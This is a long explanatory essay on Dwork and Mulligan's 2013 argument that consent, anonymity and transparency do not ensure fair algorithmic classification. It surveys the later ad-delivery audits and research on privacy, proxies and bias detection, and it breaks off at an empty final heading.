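# Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan's "It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair"

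## What was the essay, and what debate did it enter?

*It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* (2013) is a short essay by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the law and information scholar Deirdre Mulligan about what goes wrong when companies and governments use large collections of data to sort people. Dwork and Mulligan argue that much of the harm is unfairness, and that asking people's permission to use their data, hiding their names or publishing the algorithms (the procedures a computer follows) will not fix it. They say someone has to decide what fair treatment means for the decision at hand, build that into the system and test the results. They want both privacy and openness but think the two are not enough.

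The essay appeared in *Stanford Law Review Online* on September 3, 2013 (66 Stan. L. Rev. Online 35). Dwork, then at Microsoft Research, had spent much of the previous decade working on privacy. She is one of the inventors of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of an analysis will look almost the same whether or not it includes any one person's record. Analysts usually achieve this by adding a little random noise. Mulligan was then an assistant professor at UC Berkeley's School of Information and co-directed the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology.

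### The terms

"Big data" was then the popular term for the cheap collection of data from many sources and the statistical methods that draw predictions from it. Those predictions can be used for classification, which sorts people into categories that determine what they see, what a seller offers them and what a lender refuses them. Segmentation divides a public into groups that receive different information or offers, as when a political campaign sends one message to young renters and another to retired homeowners. In online behavioral advertising, an advertising network does this by recording which pages each person visits, guessing at her interests and choosing her advertisements accordingly.

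The other terms come from American discrimination law, which forbids certain kinds of discrimination based on protected attributes. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 listed race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and later laws added others, such as age and disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

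*Big Data* (2016), a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, gives examples of disparate treatment and disparate impact in lending. A lender may not refuse single people, even if data show that they repay less often than married people, because that would be disparate treatment. A lender that decides by zip code may cause a disparate impact, because some ethnic groups live close together. The lender can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but the defense can fail if a less discriminatory method would meet that need. Disparate impact matters more for the essay, since software can cause it without anyone intending it or even noticing.

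### A symposium about privacy

Dwork and Mulligan wrote the essay for a 2013 call for papers on big data from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The papers were for a workshop and a special online issue of the law review. The organizers asked for 1,500 to 2,000 words in a "highly readable style accessible to a wide audience", with at most 20 footnotes, by June 30. Their suggested questions were mostly about privacy, such as whether de-identification (stripping out whatever links a record to a person) can reduce the risks enough, and what roles consent, context and data minimization should play. A longer version of the call, which the organizer Omer Tene posted to a mailing list, mentioned discrimination and redlining, the practice of denying loans or services to whole neighborhoods, but the organizers did not include these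 among their suggested questions.

Privacy carried even more weight after Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) began in June. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013) described the workshop as one of the largest gatherings of privacy experts since the leaks. The workshop sold out and moved twice to find space. The organizers' *Big Data & Privacy* collection holds 28 papers, with Dwork and Mulligan's listed first, under the heading of new frameworks. The Stanford Law Review published eleven of them in *Privacy and Big Data* (2013), all dated September 3. On September 10, Mulligan discussed the essay on the workshop's opening panel, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society recorded.

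The format explains much about how the essay reads. Dwork and Mulligan had room for one worked example, an imaginary store discount, and for no data of their own. They list six lines of technical research on biased classification in a single sentence, without citing a source for any of them. One item on that list, a method for maximizing utility under any chosen notion of fairness, is recognizably "Fairness Through Awareness", the 2012 paper that Dwork wrote with four colleagues. Much of the essay's remedy rests on that paper, but a reader who did not already know it would miss the reference. The footnote limit cannot fully explain the missing citations, since the published essay has 17 notes and could have had 20.

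The essay's scope also widened over the summer. In a July 2013 draft, Dwork and Mulligan wrote mainly about companies and advertising. They blamed "many companies" for the illusion that classification runs without human judgment, and their one example of a system under scrutiny was online behavioral advertising. The draft's only concrete government case was in a footnote about a Department of Homeland Security system that let travelers see their passenger records but not the rules it applied to them.

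The published text blames government agencies as well as companies. It adds decisions on tax-exempt status, predictive analytics in health insurance and targeting for surveillance to the draft's discussion of advertising. Two of these additions were probably prompted by the NSA story and a scandal in May over the Internal Revenue Service singling out applicants for tax exemption by their political-sounding names. The additions change what the essay is about, since an unwanted advertisement is a minor harm and a reader of the draft could have thought the dispute was only about marketing.

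Dwork and Mulligan also made smaller edits that matter between the draft and the published essay. They changed "inevitably" to "often" in describing how the debate loops back to privacy and transparency, and they added the store discount. They also changed their conclusion that finding bias "requires data" to "requires more data", which is harder to tell an audience of privacy experts.

### The remedies on offer

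Policymakers in 2013 put most of their hope in consent. The European Union had amended its rules in 2009 to require websites to get users' consent before placing tracking files on their devices. In the United States, the Commerce Department was bringing companies and advocates together to write codes of conduct on consumer privacy. Dwork and Mulligan call such proposals narrow because consent to the use of data does not affect whether the resulting decision disadvantages anyone.

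Do Not Track, an attempt to turn the same idea into software, was a browser setting that sent a request not to be tracked with every page visit. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, was still drafting the specification in June 2013. The signal could not force a site to comply, and most sites ignored it. The W3C closed its working group in January 2019 without adopting a standard.

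Computer scientists looked for ways to keep targeted advertising while protecting the privacy of the people targeted. In Adnostic, a system that Vincent Toubiana, Solon Barocas and three colleagues proposed in 2010, a person's browser stored the record of her reading and inferred her interests from it. The advertising network sent a batch of advertisements, and the browser chose one to display. Encryption let the network bill the right advertiser without learning which advertisement had appeared. In 2011, Alexey Reznichenko and colleagues proposed a similar design for the auctions in which advertisers bid for a viewer. The broker running the auction could not link its information to any single user, even an anonymous one.

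Both designs leave the sorting in place. Someone whose browsing suggests money trouble would still get the advertisement for a payday loan, but the network would not know that she had received it. Dwork and Mulligan quote Adnostic's designers, who acknowledged that some people found behavioral advertising manipulative and discriminatory but called privacy "the dominant concern". The criticism is fair as a complaint about the whole field's priorities, but a little hard on Adnostic, whose designers promised only privacy.

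### Who had said it before

When the essay appeared in September 2013, Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, had been making its main point, that data-driven sorting adds to inequality, since the early 1990s. Dwork and Mulligan borrow his phrase "cumulative disadvantage" for the way one disadvantage leads to another. For example, a poor credit score makes a loan more expensive, which leads to missed payments and an even poorer score. They also quote his 2010 warning that automated systems may weaken the influence of biased individuals but "normalize" the much larger biases of the system itself.

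In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron wrote about government agencies that had handed decisions about people to software, and about how those people were losing the notice and hearing the law owes them. Dwork and Mulligan cite her among the writers who looked to transparency for an answer. Her subject is still close to theirs, because she too cared about how decisions turn out for the people they affect, whoever holds the data.

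The closest predecessor is *Hazarding A Guess*, a set of slides that Barocas presented to an OECD forum in October 2012, when he was a doctoral student at New York University and already one of Adnostic's designers. He proposed to "supplement privacy with other normative concerns", and named autonomy, non-discrimination and fairness. He pointed out that removing an illegal but relevant variable from a model makes its predictions less accurate. He also noted the irony that correcting for hidden discrimination requires collecting the information that the law treats as off limits. He cited Dwork's 2012 paper for the difficulty of defining fairness rigorously.

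Two of the essay's central claims, that fairness needs its own treatment and that privacy rules can hinder it, were already circulating almost a year before it appeared. Dwork and Mulligan do not cite Barocas's slides, and there are no grounds for saying they took the claims from them. They added a direct attack on the remedies of the time, a concern about public debate that Barocas had not raised in the slides, and an outline of a procedure for checking whether a system treats people fairly.

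Other contributors to the symposium stayed closer to the organizers' questions. In *Privacy and Big Data*, Polonetsky and Tene (2013) asked how to weigh privacy risks against the rewards of big data, and proposed a framework that considers who benefits, who is harmed and how likely each outcome is. This is a sensible way to handle a trade-off, but Dwork and Mulligan would object that a person can be classified unfairly without any loss of privacy, and the framework would not count that harm.

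Lerman's *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (2013) is closer in spirit to Dwork and Mulligan's essay. Lerman worried about the people whom big data leaves out, and he imagined two people to illustrate the problem. One is a professional in Manhattan who pays by card, dates online and drives with a toll transponder, and so produces data all day. The other is a man in Camden, New Jersey, who works part-time in a restaurant for cash and has no phone or computer. If stores, campaigns and agencies plan from the data, they will plan for her. Shops may not open near him and public services may overlook him, even though nobody has invaded his privacy.

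Lerman argued that American constitutional law would not help him much, since the poor are not a protected class. Lerman proposed a new principle of "data antisubordination," which would at a minimum bar the state from treating people worse in handing out public goods and services because they leave few traces in the data.

Lerman agrees with Dwork and Mulligan that privacy is too narrow a frame, but they disagree about what data to collect. Dwork and Mulligan want data on protected attributes so that auditors can test for bias. Lerman considered a rule under which collectors would first establish a person's race and class so that they could gather data evenly across groups. He called this "a sort of double privacy intrusion" and unworkable. The two positions are compatible in principle, since an auditor can test a system on a sample without asking everyone's race. Still, his remark shows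 how unwelcome a call for more sensitive data could be, even to a reader who shared Dwork and Mulligan's concerns.

### The debate to 2016

Some scholars preferred to extend the idea of privacy to cover the new harms. In *Big Data and Due Process*, an October 2013 working paper, Crawford and Schultz called them "predictive privacy harms". Their best-known example is the retailer Target, which had used customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. Target never collected that fact, so the rules on notice and consent for collection did not apply.

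Dwork and Mulligan also described a landlord who wants to keep some groups out. In the past he would have had to say so in a published advertisement, where enforcers could have found it. With predictive tools he can show the listing only to the people he wants, without stating his preference in print.

Building on Citron's work, Crawford and Schultz proposed a right to "procedural data due process". People whom a private company judges by data would get rights like those of a party in court, including the right to see the evidence and contest it. The final version of their paper appeared in the *Boston College Law Review* in 2014. The same year, Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, added that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy. The landlord example shows why both safeguards may be needed, since someone who never saw the listing does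 not know that she has anything to contest, but a regulator running tests might find the pattern.

By then "discrimination" had come to mean several things. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas sorted the complaints into three kinds. Some critics feared that firms would use data to discriminate on purpose and hide it. Others feared errors, such as samples that miss poor neighborhoods. A third group feared that even an accurate, unprejudiced model could deepen inequality, because people start from unequal positions. Barocas argued that better procedures can address the first two complaints, but that the third requires a view about who should get what.

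Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, then asked what American employment law could do about discrimination that results from data mining. They posted the paper in August 2014, and the *California Law Review* published it in 2016. They argued that data can carry the prejudice of past decision-makers into new decisions, usually without anyone intending it, so disparate treatment is hard to show. That leaves disparate impact, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find predictive patterns. Unless someone can show that the pattern is spurious, the practice would appear to be legal.

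Barocas and Selbst traced the difficulty to a split in discrimination law. Under one theory, the law should stop decision-makers from classifying people by protected attributes. Under the other, it should undo practices that keep historically oppressed groups in a lower position. Adjusting a model's results to help a disadvantaged group may fit the second theory but violate the first. This split is awkward for Dwork and Mulligan, who wanted society to settle on a standard of fairness and test systems against it.

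The argument reached the federal government in September 2014, when the FTC held a workshop on whether big data includes or excludes poor and underserved people. The report that followed in January 2016 focuses on how companies use data and largely sets aside how they collect it. The FTC told companies to ask whether their data represent everyone, whether their models account for bias, how accurate their predictions are and whether relying on them raises ethical concerns. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen wrote in a separate statement that businesses have strong reasons to seek accurate information, and that if one lender wrongly overlooks good borrowers, a competitor with a better algorithm will lend to them. That is a reasonable answer to worries about error, but it does much less to address the harder case that Barocas and Selbst described, where the prediction is right and the pattern behind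 it is the result of an old injustice.

The FTC's report cites Dwork and Mulligan in note 38 on page 8, as further reading on the concern that consumer data contain uncorrected biases. Its fuller discussion of research, on pages 25 to 32, relies on Barocas and Selbst and does not cite the essay. Within that discussion, note 162 comes closest to the essay's more unusual claim. There the FTC accepted that companies may need to collect demographic information they would not otherwise collect, to deal with data that incorporate past prejudice. It added that companies that do so should give consumers disclosures and choices where appropriate.

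## Why does permission to use data not make its use fair?

Dwork and Mulligan do not lay out their case against consent, anonymity and transparency as a formal argument, but it has roughly five steps:

1. Someone designs every classification system. The designer chooses which data to use, what to infer from them and where to draw the line between people who qualify and people who don't. Dwork and Mulligan compare such systems to maps: a mountaineer and a shopper need different maps of the same place, and each map is biased toward its purpose.
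2. Consent settles whether a company may use the data. It does not settle what the resulting sorting does to people.
3. Anonymity stops a system from naming a person. The system can still give that person a worse offer.
4. Disclosure may help people understand a system, but many algorithms are so complex, sometimes on purpose, that nobody can find the bias just by inspecting them.
5. A company can therefore get permission, hide every name and publish its code, and still treat people unfairly.

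This conclusion requires only that the remedies can fail, so one good counterexample for each would be enough. In one sentence, though, Dwork and Mulligan make a much stronger claim, that permission is "unrelated to the production of disadvantage or discrimination". This fits poorly with their remark just before it that control over personal data can affect fairness indirectly.

### A test on Google's advertisements

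Within a year, researchers had produced data to test the essay's claims. In 2014 Google had a page called Ad Settings, where people could see and change the gender and interests it had recorded for them. Because the page offered both transparency and control, it was a convenient place to test them. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014; journal version 2015) studied it in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, using AdFisher, a program they wrote to simulate web users and compare the ads those users received.

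In their best-known experiment, the researchers created 1,000 simulated users, each a separate copy of the Firefox browser. AdFisher set the gender to female for a randomly chosen half and to male for the rest. All of them visited the same 100 employment websites and then the *Times of India* site, where AdFisher recorded the ads Google served. The researchers used 900 of the users to train a program to predict a user's gender setting from the ads, and it was right for 93% of the other 100. To check that this was not luck, they shuffled the gender labels a million times and found that a random labeling almost never did as well (p < 0.00005).

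The advertisements that best identified the male users came from a career coaching service and promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

This result came from one of five gender experiments that Datta and his colleagues ran, and the other four were inconclusive. When they repeated the setup two months later, the coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male users, but that was too few to establish anything. The study therefore doesn't show how common such differences were. One case is enough for Dwork and Mulligan's purposes, though, and this is a good one because the only difference between the groups was a setting on a page that Google had built to give people control.

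The experiment also suggests that anonymity does not prevent different treatment. None of the 1,000 users was a real person, so none had a name to hide, but the two groups still received different advertisements.

Another AdFisher experiment tested how much the Ad Settings page disclosed. Half of the simulated users visited 100 websites about substance abuse while the other half waited. The first half then saw 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation center called the Watershed, 16% of the ads they received. The other half saw no Watershed ads. Yet Ad Settings listed no interests for either group. The Watershed's site was among the 100, so the most likely explanation is remarketing, in which an advertiser shows ads to people who have already visited its site. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, *Fewer women than men are shown Google ads related to high-paying jobs*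 (2015), Google had begun to point out this limitation on the page.

This supports the essay less than it seems to, because a defender of transparency could reply that Google disclosed too little and should disclose more. The search for a culprit is better evidence for Dwork and Mulligan's claim that bias can persist even after generous disclosure.

### Who was responsible?

Mulligan worked with the AdFisher researchers and Jael Makagon, a colleague at Berkeley, to explain the gender difference. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) lists several possible causes. Google could have programmed its system to favor men. The coaching service could have asked for men, though it denied this and said it wanted people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. Those criteria could work as proxies, variables that reveal a protected attribute without naming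 it. But the simulated users had all behaved identically, so Google had no reason to think the simulated men were older or richer.

The other possible causes are harder to detect. Other advertisers might have outbid the coaching service to reach women. Or real women might have clicked on the advertisement less often than real men, and Google's system might have learned from those clicks to show it to men.

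In the bidding case, each advertiser's instructions and the rules of the auction could look neutral separately but produce bias together. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this in a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology, which they ran in 191 countries and intended to be gender neutral. Anyone reading the algorithm's code would have seen only that it favored cheaper views, but the advertisement reached over 20% more men than women because advertisers prize young women as an audience and pay more to reach them.

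Still, Datta and colleagues could not determine who or what was responsible in the Google case because they could not see inside the advertising system. With records of the bids and clicks, they might have been able to. So an investigator needs disclosure, even if disclosure alone doesn't reveal the bias. Dwork and Mulligan would accept this, since they include disclosure among their remedies.

The 2018 team also bought advertisements to see what Google would allow. Google's review process did not stop job advertisements aimed explicitly at one gender. A housing advertisement aimed at people with interests that correlate with gender appeared over 23,000 times in about a day, 75% of the time to men.

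American law had a gap here. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids job advertisements that indicate a preference for one sex, whatever the advertiser intended, but it covers only employers, employment agencies and labor organizations. Datta and colleagues concluded that it probably applied to neither Google nor the coaching service. The Fair Housing Act's similar ban applies to everyone, but platforms could still invoke Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that other people create. The 2018 paper argued that a platform should lose this shield if it steers advertisements toward or away from a protected group without instructions from the advertiser. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court refused to apply the shield at an early stage of the case and let a woman pursue her claim that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her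 because of her age and sex.

### What the platforms changed

Most of the evidence since the Google experiments comes from Facebook. In March 2019, after a legal settlement, Facebook stopped letting advertisers choose audiences by demographic group for housing, job and credit ads. Like a consent rule, this change limited who could use which data.

Experiments from before the change had already given reason to doubt that this would be enough. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) gave Facebook different advertisements with the same audience settings and bidding strategy. On average, over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding advertisements were men, and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics advertisements were women. The researchers then made the pictures so transparent that people could not see them but a computer could. The skew stayed the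 same, which strongly suggests that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures and choosing the audience itself.

MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) described a later audit, which found that the skew remained after the change. The researchers compared advertisements for two delivery jobs with the same qualifications, one at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and one at Instacart, where most were women. Facebook's system produced a skew even though the researchers chose no demographic audience.

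A 2022 settlement with the Justice Department instead required Facebook's parent company, Meta, to measure who actually saw its housing advertisements. Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advertisement with those of the eligible audience, then raises or lowers bids to close the gap. The settlement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026, according to the department's announcement, which Stoyanovich (2024) reproduced for her students in *Transparency in online ad delivery*.

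Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the system on for one ad in each pair and off for the other. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the audience without the system differed from the target by more than 10%, meaning that over a tenth of the views would have had to move to another group to match it. With the system on, the difference was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15 of them.

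Advertisers reached 9.82% fewer people with the average advertisement and paid 12.02% more to reach each person. In four of six tests with a hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it, so the system had partly achieved equality by showing the advertisement to fewer people. The system also worked much less well for job and credit advertisements, which Meta had added voluntarily. The settlement also has an odd loophole, since an advertisement would count as perfectly balanced if a hundred men each saw it once and one woman saw it a hundred times.

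Even so, this sequence is about the best evidence there is for Dwork and Mulligan's diagnosis. Taking demographic options away from advertisers left the skew in place, while measuring and correcting the results reduced it.

The most recent audit shows that a small design choice can matter. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. For 31 weeks in 2024, the agency ran two campaigns that were identical except for one setting. The first was set to get as many clicks as possible, and the second to get as many visitors as possible who went on to use the agency's website. Among users whose gender Google had labeled, men received 55% of the views in the first campaign. The second had no consistent skew, with men receiving 48.6% overall. Corpus and Koenecke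 could not isolate the cause, but men clicked on the first campaign's advertisements more often, so a system designed to maximize clicks may have shown them the advertisements more. The agency did not choose to favor men, but its choice to maximize clicks is the kind of decision Dwork and Mulligan had in mind when they wrote that classification systems carry their designers' values.

### Is permission really "unrelated" to fairness?

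A year after the essay appeared, Dwork defended its strongest claim at an FTC workshop on September 15, 2014. When the moderator asked whether techniques such as de-identification had a role to play, she answered that privacy and fairness are "completely unrelated" and that she didn't see what de-identification had to do with the discussion.

Dwork argued that hiding information from a classifier can make it less fair. Suppose a small minority steers its bright students toward mathematics, and the majority steers its own toward finance. A crude program that finds bright students by looking for finance students will miss those in the minority. A better program would have to take each student's group into account.

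Pamela Dixon, who founded the World Privacy Forum, replied that privacy and fairness are aligned. She wanted to know whether people had given their data voluntarily or under coercion, and whether they knew which category they were in. She also argued that some facts, such as an HIV diagnosis, are so prejudicial that companies should consider not collecting them. Earlier she had described victims of domestic violence, who have to be classified as victims to get help and may pay more for health insurance because of that label.

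Dwork then retreated a little, saying that she did care about privacy but that "intellectually, mathematically, privacy and fairness are not necessarily the same thing". This claim is far weaker and hard to deny. She added that Dixon was really describing decision-makers who cannot be trusted to ignore what they know, and that withholding information from them was "probably very reasonable".

Some of the disagreement was about words. Dixon called for "statistical parity", which to computer scientists means that different groups receive each outcome at the same rate. In the World Privacy Forum's *WPF urges FTC to focus on providing statistical parity for consumers*, the term covers the fairness of the whole process, including how companies collect the data. By that definition, taking data without permission is unfair however the data is later used. Dwork was talking about how the classifier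 treats people, and a classifier can treat people badly even when they gave their data willingly.

But even on Dwork's meaning of fairness, "unrelated" is too strong, because permission can change who is in the data and therefore who gets picked. Suppose that, in her example, the minority's students distrust the program and refuse to share their records. The program then learns almost entirely from the majority and has no chance to detect that mathematics matters.

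It is harder to say how often this happens. The closest evidence concerns people whom Google cannot label, which is different from people refusing consent. Corpus and Koenecke write that users without a gender label are more likely to be poor or non-binary, partly because people with little money tend to leave fewer traces online. An advertiser who tries to correct a skew by targeting men and women separately will miss all of these users. When Corpus and Koenecke included them in their correction, the men's share of views in the skewed campaign fell only from 55% to 54.7%. When they left them out, it fell to 52.2%. In this campaign at least, missing labels made unfairness harder to fix.

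Privacy can also prevent discrimination directly. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist on the same FTC panel, described an experiment in which he and his colleagues sent applications to over 4,000 American employers. The candidates had equivalent résumés, but their social media profiles revealed different religions. Some employers looked up the profiles, and the Muslim candidate got fewer interview invitations than the Christian one. Anonymity or a private profile would have helped him. Mark MacCarthy, who represented the software industry, gave the older example of orchestras that hid musicians behind a screen at auditions and began hiring far more women.

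This suggests that a system can have either consent or fairness without the other, as the essay's five steps require. But a rule about consent can still make a system more or less fair, depending on who refuses and what the decision-maker would have done with their information.

Relying on consent also has practical problems. Acquisti reported that people who feel in control of their data tend to take more risks with it. Stuart Pratt, who spoke for the consumer data industry, remembered a browser that asked him to approve every cookie, the small file a website uses to recognize a visitor. He soon began closing the notices unread so he could see the page.

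In *Privacy for All*, Ekstrand, Joshaghani and Mehrpouyan (2018) took up the relationship between privacy and fairness, which Dwork had dismissed. They cite the essay as an argument for shifting attention from privacy to fairness, and propose "expanding the lens" to include both. This slightly overstates the essay's position, since Dwork and Mulligan wanted to keep privacy protections. But Ekstrand and his colleagues also ask whether privacy protection is itself fair, a question Dwork and Mulligan don't raise. They would call it fair only if neither the chance of a failure nor the expected harm from one depends on whether someone belongs to a protected group.

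New York's taxi records show how a protection can leave some people more exposed than others. After the city released trip logs in 2014, it was possible to combine them with a public list of drivers and pick out four who worked little during Muslim prayer hours. The release exposed something about these men that it did not expose about most of their colleagues.

Ekstrand and colleagues also point out that a loss of privacy can benefit some people more than others. Credit scoring requires companies to keep files on nearly every borrower. People who could already borrow easily gained little from this, while people whom lenders had refused because of their race or sex probably gained a good deal. The three researchers think the loss of privacy was worth it. That judgment requires considering privacy and fairness together, which is hard to do while insisting that they are unrelated.

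### Bubbles that people choose

Dwork and Mulligan make a separate argument about segmentation. The harms discussed so far fall on the person whom a system sorts. The writer Eli Pariser uses the term "filter bubble" for a personalized stream of information that narrows what a person sees. Someone inside a filter bubble may not feel harmed, and may even be delighted with it.

Dwork and Mulligan worry that a use of data one person has agreed to can still harm everyone else. They think democracy depends on people running into facts and opinions they did not ask for, as they might on a sidewalk or in a public park. If everyone freely chooses an agreeable stream of news, the public may have little left to discuss together, even though nobody has lost any privacy.

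Giving people more choice can't fix the fragmentation of public debate, because their choices help cause it. A button that showed people the web without personalization would help only those who pressed it. This reasoning seems right, but it depends on the factual premise that fragmentation damages public debate. Dwork and Mulligan assert this without evidence, and admit that the whole subject is "a conceptual muddle".

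Later field experiments have given the premise mixed support at best. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed a random group of these users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers detected no change in the group's views on any of eight measures, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims.

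Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, studied over 23,000 Facebook users and over 21,000 Instagram users. They gave some of them a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, neither their polarization nor their political knowledge had changed significantly.

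How hostile posts are may matter more than whether readers agree with them. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Over ten days, people who saw less hostility came to feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more came to feel about two points colder.

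These experiments measured individuals' opinions and feelings, whereas Dwork and Mulligan were worried about shared debate. A feed could leave everyone's opinions unchanged and still give people fewer subjects to argue about together. Experiments that change the feeds of scattered individuals can't rule that out.

The result that fits the essay best comes from *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues but not more hostile toward the other party. People who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This fits Dwork and Mulligan's point that bubbles are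 often partly chosen and partly imposed, because users' own choices about whom to follow preserved the effect of a feed that had been imposed on them.

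## Does protecting sensitive data make discrimination harder to find?

Dwork and Mulligan argue that privacy rules can get in the way of fairness. If the rules forbid recording customers' race or sex, nobody can check directly whether a system treats people differently on those grounds. They present this as the worst case and don't claim that it always happens.

### A discount for men

Dwork and Mulligan give the example of a store that offers a discount to customers whose records fit an innocent-looking pattern, such as "shops for free weights and men's shirts". Men will routinely get the discount and women hardly ever will, even though the program has no information about anyone's sex and nobody at the store set out to favor men.

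Dwork and Mulligan give no figures, so the ones here are invented. The store has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers, and 400 of the men and 20 of the women qualify for the discount. An auditor with a record of each customer's sex can see that 40% of men and 2% of women got it. Without that record, she can see only that 420 of the 2,000 customers, or 21%, got it. She would see the same 21% if men and women had qualified at equal rates, or if 42% of the women and none of the men had qualified.

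American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a hiring practice deserves a closer look if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. In the store, women's rate is one-twentieth of men's, far below that threshold, but nobody can calculate the ratio without knowing who the women are.

A real system might use hundreds of variables, none of which is enough by itself to tell men from women, so the problem would be harder to spot than in this example, where anyone who read the words "men's shirts" would guess it. The arithmetic is the same for a loan, which matters more than a catalog. Mark MacCarthy, the software industry's representative on the FTC panel in 2014, rightly said that society has much less reason to worry about who receives a catalog than about the uses of data that the law already regulates, such as lending.

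### Why deleting the attribute doesn't help

Deleting the protected attribute, sex, from the data would leave the store's discount as it was and take away the auditor's evidence. The store's program never had that attribute, and the shopping records worked as a proxy. If the store also deleted the shirts, razors or shoe sizes might become proxies instead. Pamela Dixon, who argued with Dwork about privacy on the FTC panel, agreed with her about proxies. Dixon compared them to a jack-in-the-box, because when a company takes one out, "another will step up".

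Withholding a protected attribute can also make a system less accurate, as in Dwork's example of a minority whose bright students study mathematics instead of finance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 900 majority students and 100 minority students, and that a tenth of each group is exceptionally able. The 90 able majority students are the only ones in their group who study finance. In the minority group, the ten able students study mathematics, and ten less able students study finance.

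A program that has no data on group membership and picks finance students will be right about 90 of the 100 people it chooses. Despite this high accuracy, all ten minority students it picks are wrong choices, and it misses every able minority student. Picking mathematics students as well would not help much if hundreds of ordinary majority students also study mathematics.

An auditor could easily miss this, even with a record of each student's group, because the program picks exactly 10% of both groups. She would also need to know which students were able. So when Dwork and Mulligan write that rooting out bias "requires more data", they may be asking for much more than each person's race or sex.

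A program that had data on each student's group could select finance students from the majority and mathematics students from the minority, and classify everyone correctly. In Dwork's medical example, hearing voices may be a sign of schizophrenia in one population and part of a common religious experience in another. We would want a doctor to consider this difference, but an employer or lender who applied different rules to different races would risk committing disparate treatment.

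### When hiding information helps

Panelists also described two cases in which hiding information seemed to prevent discrimination: orchestras that put musicians behind a screen, and job applicants whose online profiles revealed their religion. The published studies of both cases offer weaker evidence than the panelists' summaries suggested.

MacCarthy said that once the screens went up, hiring "suddenly" became 50-50. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, in *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), reported a slower change. Women's share of the players in the top five American orchestras rose from less than 5% in 1970 to about 25% by the time of the study, and Goldin and Rouse credited the screen with only part of the rise. They concluded that the screen had helped women, but acknowledged that some of their estimates were imprecise and that one persistent effect was in the opposite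 direction. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the paper's most quoted figures had little statistical support.

Acquisti told the panel that both religion and sexual orientation had affected how employers treated applicants. But when he and Christina Fong published the experiment in 2020, they reported no difference between the gay and straight candidates. The Muslim candidate got fewer invitations than the Christian one, but the difference was not statistically significant nationally. It was much clearer in areas that leaned Republican. Acquisti's broader point still holds. American law discourages employers from asking about religion in an interview, but they can find out with a search engine.

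I would not rely much on either study alone, but it is hard to doubt that some people discriminate less when they lack the information to do it. This doesn't undermine Dwork and Mulligan's claim about detection, because both studies needed the information that the screen or a private profile would hide. Goldin and Rouse used the musicians' names in audition records to work out who was a woman. Acquisti and Fong knew each candidate's religion because they had assigned it.

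### Separating the decision from the check

Both sides can therefore get much of what they want if the decision-maker doesn't have the sensitive data and someone else uses it to check the results. American employers already do something like this. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020) explain in *Awareness in Practice* that employers may not use demographic records to choose whom to hire, but may use them to evaluate the outcomes and change their procedures.

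Some financial firms separate building a model from testing it for discrimination. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organizations. Those in finance said that a compliance team tests each finished model using data on race that the engineers never see, and sends the model back if it discriminates. The secrecy is partly meant to stop engineers from designing a model just to pass the test. But it may also keep them from learning much about how their model affects people.

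This arrangement would detect the store's discount, but it would not by itself fix the program that picks students, because that program needs information about each student's group to choose well.

### Who has the data?

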